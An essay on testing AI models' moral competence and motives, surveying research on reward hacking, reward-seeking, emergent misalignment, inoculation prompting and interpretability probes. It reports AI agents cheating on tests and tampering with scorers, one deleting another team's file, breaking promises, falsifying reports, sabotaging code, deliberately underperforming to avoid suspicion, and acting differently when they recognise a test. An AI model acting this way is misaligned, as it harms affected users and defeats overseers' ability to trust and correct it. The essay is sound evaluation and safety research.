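Even perfect consistency wouldn't show that a model's answers depend on what matters morally. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

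This is close to Arpaly's formula for when people deserve praise. Kant's grocer performs well, because the child gets a fair price. But competence seems to require less than moral worth does. A skilled swindler can be very good at noticing that a customer is lonely and confused, because he is looking for such people. If we asked him for ethical advice, he might base an excellent answer on all the relevant facts without caring about any of them. A model could also be competent at giving moral advice without any good will.

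The distinction matters in practice because a model can imitate moral reasoning from its training data. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*, which is that nothing about how language models work guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to express. The models have also been trained on most published moral test questions and on discussions of the answers.

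Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that models haven't seen before, written so that a familiar-looking answer would be wrong. One example is a question about an odd family relationship resulting from artificial insemination. They also propose changing one detail of a case at a time. The verdict on a lie to one's spouse should depend on whether the lie is part of planning a surprise party, but not on whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Testers should also vary the wording and format, since models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply. Because morality varies between cultures, Haas and colleagues suggest that different places may need different tests.

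These are good tests of what a model's answers depend on, and raising the price in the pension dilemma was a small test of this kind. Claude Sonnet's answers depended on the cost to the customer, which is relevant, and seem to have depended on irrelevant wording as well. But a model could pass every such test and still have learned to respond to the relevant facts only because its trainers rewarded it, as the invisible hand in Arpaly's imagined world rewards merchants for doing right. Joshua May, who co-wrote the roadmap, doesn't think current models are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

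### What a single score can hide

A score of "82 per cent honest" may mostly reflect the wording of the test. Testers can address this by shuffling the options, rewriting the questions without changing any relevant fact, and publishing the spread of results along with the average. They also need to vary who or what does the scoring, since *STONIC* (2026) reports that the values people attribute to a model change with the scorer. The *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the system picks each word, can also change results considerably. In Libert and colleagues' test of insider trading, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3 per cent of runs at the lowest temperature and 53.3 per cent at a medium one.

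A high score can also mean that the model didn't have to work out which facts mattered, for example because the question mentioned only that a customer was elderly, confused and short of money. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing six models with people on two kinds of case. On standard ethical vignettes, the models generally did better than people without training in philosophy. When the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than those people. MINT Lab highlights Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which became much worse at identifying the relevant facts.

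This weakness may not be general. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added morally irrelevant noise to cases and found that it changed how many considerations eight models listed but had little effect on the moral content of their lists. Listing what matters is easier than acting on it, so evaluators should also test a customer-service model with the buried facts when it has a sale to make.

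Finally, the score may reflect a role the model is playing rather than the model itself. Ward and colleagues found that a model can be consistently truthful in some contexts but in others mirror its earlier behaviour in the conversation. In Starace and Soule's dungeon game, by contrast, a character with an evil role sometimes behaved well. Models may also play a role imperfectly. Huang and colleagues found that four models picked the option that expressed a given value 88.7 per cent of the time, but did somewhat worse when told to act as a person who held that value. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cautions that a personality measured by questionnaire may not last through a long conversation.

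We can test how a role affects a model's choices by giving it the same choice with the role, without it, and with an opposite role, both in a new conversation and late in a long one. If the model's honesty disappears when we remove the instruction to be honest, the instruction was responsible. Small details count as part of the role. Libert and colleagues cite an experiment in which calling an agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name changed its rate of blackmail more than removing its motive did.

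A company that always runs its model with the same instructions needs to know how the model behaves under those instructions more than how it would behave without them. It can reasonably call its sales assistant honest if the assistant stays honest when customers phrase things badly, wander off topic, and talk for an hour. But if the company gives the same model new instructions and a different job, it should test the model again, because the honesty may not carry over.

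## Telling apart AI motives that produce the same outputs

We can better predict whether an assistant's honesty will carry over to a new job if we know what makes it honest in the old one. Suppose a coding assistant always tells users when its program fails a test. It may do this out of concern for users, who need software that works. It may do it from habit, because nearly every answer it learned from ended with a line about failed tests. Or it may do it to please its *grader*, the automated process that scored its answers during training. In that case it resembles Kant's grocer, who deals honestly to keep his customers.

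A model can be treated as having "concern" for the user, for the purpose of predicting its conduct, if its actions depend on how things turn out for the user, whether or not it feels anything. Each motive would probably lead to the following conduct.

| Situation | Concern for users | Habit | Pleasing the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary task | Reports the failure | Reports the failure | Reports the failure |
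| The program fails in an unfamiliar way | Reports it if the user would want to know | May say nothing, because nothing triggers the habit | Reports it if the grader seems likely to reward that |
| The grader seems to reward claims of success | Reports the failure | Reports the failure | Hides the failure |
| The model thinks nobody is grading it | Reports the failure | Reports the failure | Hard to predict |

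Training doesn't determine which of these motives a model develops, because the grader scores only what the model does. The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training constrains a model's motives even less than its actions. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes a framework in which rewarding a behaviour also strengthens whatever motive produced it. If an assistant happens to report failures to please the grader early in training, each reward makes it more likely to act from that motive again. Another assistant could earn the same rewards out of concern for users and finish training with the same record of behaviour.

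Simpler systems have already learned to do the right thing for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing program that trainers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. The paper also mentions a program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

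### Counting how often a model cheats

Testers can count bad conduct without knowing the motives behind it. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of *reward hacking*, or getting a good result through a loophole instead of doing the task properly. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of 20 models, at 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8.

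Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

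Suppose an agent told to free up space deletes a file that another team is using. It may not have checked whether anyone needed the file. It may have known and given the other team's work no weight, or it may have assumed that it had permission. These explanations suggest very different things about the agent, but each adds one run to the count of deletions. Testers could learn more by changing the scenario. If the agent deletes the file even when it has already freed enough space, it can't be doing so to meet its target. If it leaves the file alone once there is a note naming its users, ignorance becomes a better explanation than indifference.

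An average cheating rate can also obscure which scenarios a model cheats in. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a rate of 4 per cent, and so does a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The first has something like one of Doris's local traits, and may pose little risk to a company that never gives it that kind of task, while the second could cheat on any task.

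A low rate doesn't establish the motive either. A model could score well because it left the file alone for the other team's sake or because it guessed that it was being tested for cheating. A company choosing between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash should still take the difference seriously, because a gap of 62 percentage points, whatever explains it, is good evidence about how the models would behave in work similar to the scenarios.

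It is less clear what the rates imply about other work. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) quotes the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about settings where more is at stake. That is plausible if the model cheats because it cares only about its score, since it would presumably care about it in important tasks too. It is less plausible if it cheats because it treats minor tasks as unimportant. Among Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren, cheating on one test only weakly predicted cheating on another, and we would need similar comparisons between tasks to know how far a model's cheating generalises.

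Testers also miss some cheating. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tests of hacking skill, in which the model must find a hidden string of letters and numbers. All five sometimes broke the rules, for example by searching the internet for the answer. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), and Claude Mythos Preview, which had the lowest rate, did so in 7.8 per cent. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because it used another language model to check the records for cheating, and that model may have missed some. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own figures, which cover only what its detection tool found.

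AISI added that a model can cheat without having anything like a human intention to deceive. In one case, an error in the set-up made a task impossible to complete in the normal way. The model kept trying and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute and set off a security alert. Either a motive to get a high score by any means or a learned habit of never giving up might produce this behaviour.

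### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure one motive directly. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, so they change that belief and see whether the behaviour changes.

To make the model believe that the grader had a particular preference, they trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and transcripts of company meetings, written as though the belief were true. They didn't just state the preference in the model's instructions, because a capable model might not believe it or might realise it was being tested. The documents described only what the grader and others preferred, because if they had shown AI models acting on those preferences, the model might simply have copied that behaviour.

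Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) first ran experiments that changed models' beliefs about one party at a time, and the results were misleading. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law favoured a certain style of code, the model began to use that style because it reasoned that the leadership must support European law. A model that wants to please users could similarly adopt the grader's favourite style because it assumes that users like it too.

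They therefore set the grader against someone else. In the programming language Python, a programmer can build a list with a one-line expression or with a longer loop, and neither is better in general. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers the one-line version and users prefer loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is:

grader gap = how often the first copy writes one-line lists − how often the second copy does

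If the first copy writes lists 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that writes whatever users want should have a negative gap, and a model that writes lists from habit should have a gap near zero. But a gap near zero could also mean the documents had little effect, or the grader and the users influenced the model equally.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. The researchers also tested a version of the same model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model,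 based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to reward-hack less thoroughly.

The main results come from snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken at different stages of a training run meant only to make the model more capable. The run included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other they said the reverse.

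| Snapshot | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds that the early snapshot would break its promise, and multiplied the late snapshot's odds by about 68. The late snapshot also followed the grader more than the early one did in a second test, where the model would suffer if it didn't falsify reports to a regulator.

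The 9 per cent figure matters as much as the 87, because someone who tested the late snapshot only while it believed that the grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its word nine times in ten, and might reasonably have called it trustworthy. Its honesty depended on the grader much as the grocer's fair prices depended on his trade. The task was the same in both conditions, so the comparison is unusually direct evidence about a motive.

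This result doesn't show that the model cared only about its grade. After the early snapshot read either set of documents, it broke its promise much less often than before. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. That would be a further influence on the model, unrelated to whose preference the documents described.

### Limits of the contrast test

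Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Models with either motive would behave alike as long as the grader had some power over them, but might behave quite differently afterwards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the bad behaviour of current models as still "somewhat incoherent", so a model may not have any one of these motives all the time.

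A result also applies only to the kind of task tested. Højmark and colleagues mostly used coding tasks, where models get a lot of training and the grader's standards are often obvious. The same model might think about graders when it writes code but never when it comforts someone after a bereavement.

The effect doesn't seem to be universal either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this sort of training, and did not find it. Perhaps Olmo's training was too short or too narrow to produce the tendency, or the method works less well on that model. Either way, it would be a mistake to assume every model with this kind of training is secretly trying to satisfy its grader.

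In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader asked whether the test works only because developers don't yet use it in training. If they used it to train away reward-seeking, models might learn to distrust the test's documents, and developers would then lose one of their better ways to detect the problem.

### Why more varied training may not help

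*Physics of RL*, which uses a toy mathematical model of training, hypothesises that training a model on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader rewards can help with every task, while a specialised habit helps with only one kind. So adding tasks where a bad habit doesn't work, an obvious way to get rid of the habit, could also encourage reward-seeking.

For example, suppose the developer can run 1,000 rewarded attempts. If they all come from one kind of task, training could reinforce a habit that suits that task up to 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, training could reinforce each specialised habit only ten times, but it could still reinforce the strategy of pleasing the grader up to 1,000 times.

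In the toy model, this can happen even if an AI hardly ever thinks about reward at first, provided the training tasks are varied enough. For each tenfold drop in how common such thoughts were at the start, the variety of tasks had to be multiplied by about the same factor for them to become dominant by the end. A toy model leaves out most of what happens in real training, but Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which should help researchers test such arguments on real models.

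Concern for users also works in many kinds of task, so variety alone doesn't explain why training would favour pleasing the grader. Training favours it when the grader makes mistakes. If the grader sometimes gives full marks to a program that only looks finished, a model that aims for high marks will score higher than one that aims for a working program. Developers who want varied training to produce concern for users therefore also need graders that are hard to fool.

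### The same act with a different reason

Two experiments from 2025 kept a model's conduct in training the same but changed the reason for it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The trained model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none.

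Betley and colleagues then trained another copy on the same flawed code, but in the new requests users asked for insecure code for an innocent purpose, such as a computer security class. That copy gave almost no such answers. Both copies were trained on the same outputs, so the difference must have come from what the requests implied about why an assistant would write insecure code.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in more realistic training. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, they gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, including code for the study itself. Ordinary safety training with chat-like examples made it behave well in chats, but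 it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks.

The researchers then added a line to the training instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Judged only by their conduct in training, the models with and without permission would look equally bad, but the one with permission behaved much better elsewhere.

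In Austin's terms, the request from the security class looks like a justification. There is nothing wrong with giving a teacher the flawed code she asked for, so the assistant needs no excuse. Permission to cheat on a test seems to work the same way if it comes from the people who run the test. Once they say they want to find the loopholes, using one is no longer cheating, just as taking $20 from a friend's wallet isn't theft if she has told you to help yourself.

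If the assistant had sincerely believed that its flawed code was safe, it would have an excuse, but the act would still be wrong. Researchers could test whether excuses have the same effect by training a model on the same code with clear signs that the assistant had made an honest mistake. If that model also stayed well behaved, the act's being permissible can't be what protects a model from learning bad character.

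A common explanation of these experiments gives some reason to expect this result. It holds that training makes a model more like the sort of assistant that would have given those answers. An assistant that slips flawed code to a trusting user is probably malicious, but one that gives it to a teacher who asked for it may just be obliging. So permission weakens the inference from the act to a bad motive. Holly Smith thought that excuses work by blocking this inference, but justifications block it too, and an honest mistake presumably would as well.

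A more revealing case would be one where permission doesn't make the act right. The people who run a test can allow an agent to cheat on it, but they can't make it right for the agent to delete another team's files. Suppose a developer trained a model to delete such files with its operator's permission, and the model behaved well in other settings. Since the permission couldn't make the deletions right, it would have worked by making them look obedient. A model's willingness to harm outsiders whenever its operator allowed it would be a poor sign of good character.

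Permission also has practical limits. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial solution that can still have undesirable effects. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes going further by deliberately giving the model a fairly harmless form of reward-seeking, so that if flawed training teaches it to cheat, it learns to cheat from that motive rather than a more dangerous one. This might reduce the damage, but some of the model's good conduct would then come from wanting approval, which the contrast test was designed to detect.

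These experiments show that the reason behind an act can affect what a model learns from it. They are better evidence about training than about any finished model, since they don't give a customer a way to tell which reasons shaped a well-behaved assistant.

### Asking the model

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of it is frank. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late o3 snapshot for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that the grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. In another, from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, a model that had obtained the correct answers without authorisation deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

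When a model gives a reason that reflects badly on it and then acts on that reason, we should usually believe it, because the act fits and there is no obvious reason for the model to invent it. When a model gives no such reason, that is much weaker evidence that it lacks the motive. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 snapshots wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of runs but aimed their actions at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of runs, the model aimed at the grader without writing about it.

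A model's reasoning can mention a relevant consideration that doesn't decide what the model does. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but then carried them out, and that Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. In a person, the first would look like weakness of will and the second like rationalisation. For a model, both cases show at least that someone who read only the sentence about the rules would have predicted the wrong act.

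Asking models about their motives afterwards works no better. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. Some may have judged that it was allowed, while others may have been unable to tell reliably why they acted, like the people in the card-trick experiments who explained choices they hadn't made. A reward-seeking model also has a motive to deny that it seeks reward, if it expects a denial to score better than a confession. The essay *Stated values, revealed habits* gives this as a reason to distrust what models say about their preferences in general.

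A stated reason is still useful because we can test it. Suppose an assistant says it mentioned a failed test because the user was about to release the program. We can give it the same task with a user who is only practising, and then with a grader who seems to dislike bad news. If the assistant's behaviour changes with the grader but not with the user's plans, its explanation was probably wrong.

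### Looking inside the model

Researchers in the field of *interpretability* examine a model's internal activity in ways that nobody can examine a person's. One tool, a *probe*, is a small program that learns to recognise from this activity whether the model is representing something, such as the presence of a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of this sort detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the instructions didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

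Being aware of a grader is different from acting for its approval. A nurse may know that her supervisor is watching and still be gentle with a patient for the patient's sake. To find out whether the awareness makes a difference, researchers have to interfere with it. When Anthropic altered Claude Fable 5's internal activity to counteract its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

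This is better evidence of motive than the probe alone, because it shows that the representation affected what the model did. The evidence would be stronger if an equally large but unrelated change to the model's activity had less effect, since almost any interference might make a model perform worse. The result also doesn't show how much of the model's good conduct depends on the grader. To credit the model with concern for users, researchers would have to find a representation of users' interests and show that weakening it made the model less helpful, even when the grader's preferences stayed the same.

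Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Fable 5 represents easily exploited tasks differently from other tasks, and that this difference grew during training. A model that can distinguish between them could cheat only where cheating would work.

But a model can notice a loophole without wanting to use it, just as an honest cashier may notice that the till is unlocked and go to find the key to lock it. To learn what the model does with the information, we would still have to compare how it behaves with and without a loophole.

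### When a model recognises a test

All of these methods are less reliable if the model realises it is being tested, because it may then behave differently. Højmark and colleagues found that some models, when openly asked to choose between the grader's preference and the user's, chose the user's because they thought that was what the graders would reward. Anyone who looked only at the answers would have counted them as evidence of concern for users.

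Testers can make a model less likely to suspect that it is being tested. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, and Højmark and colleagues put the crucial information into documents that the model reads before the test begins. *Stated values, revealed habits* recommends replacing simple moral dilemmas with realistic tasks in which the value being tested is only one detail among many. Realistic tasks also better represent the work a model will actually do, so they are worth using even if the model never suspects a test.

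When a model recognises that it is being tested, this usually weakens the evidence from good behaviour more than the evidence from bad behaviour. A model that tells the truth in what it thinks is a test may be doing so to impress the testers, whereas one that cheats probably wasn't trying very hard to impress them. But a model might also cheat because it has decided that the scenario is fictional and nobody can get hurt, just as a kind person may lie in a card game. Testers should therefore check whether the model believed the team was real before concluding that it would have deleted a real team's file.
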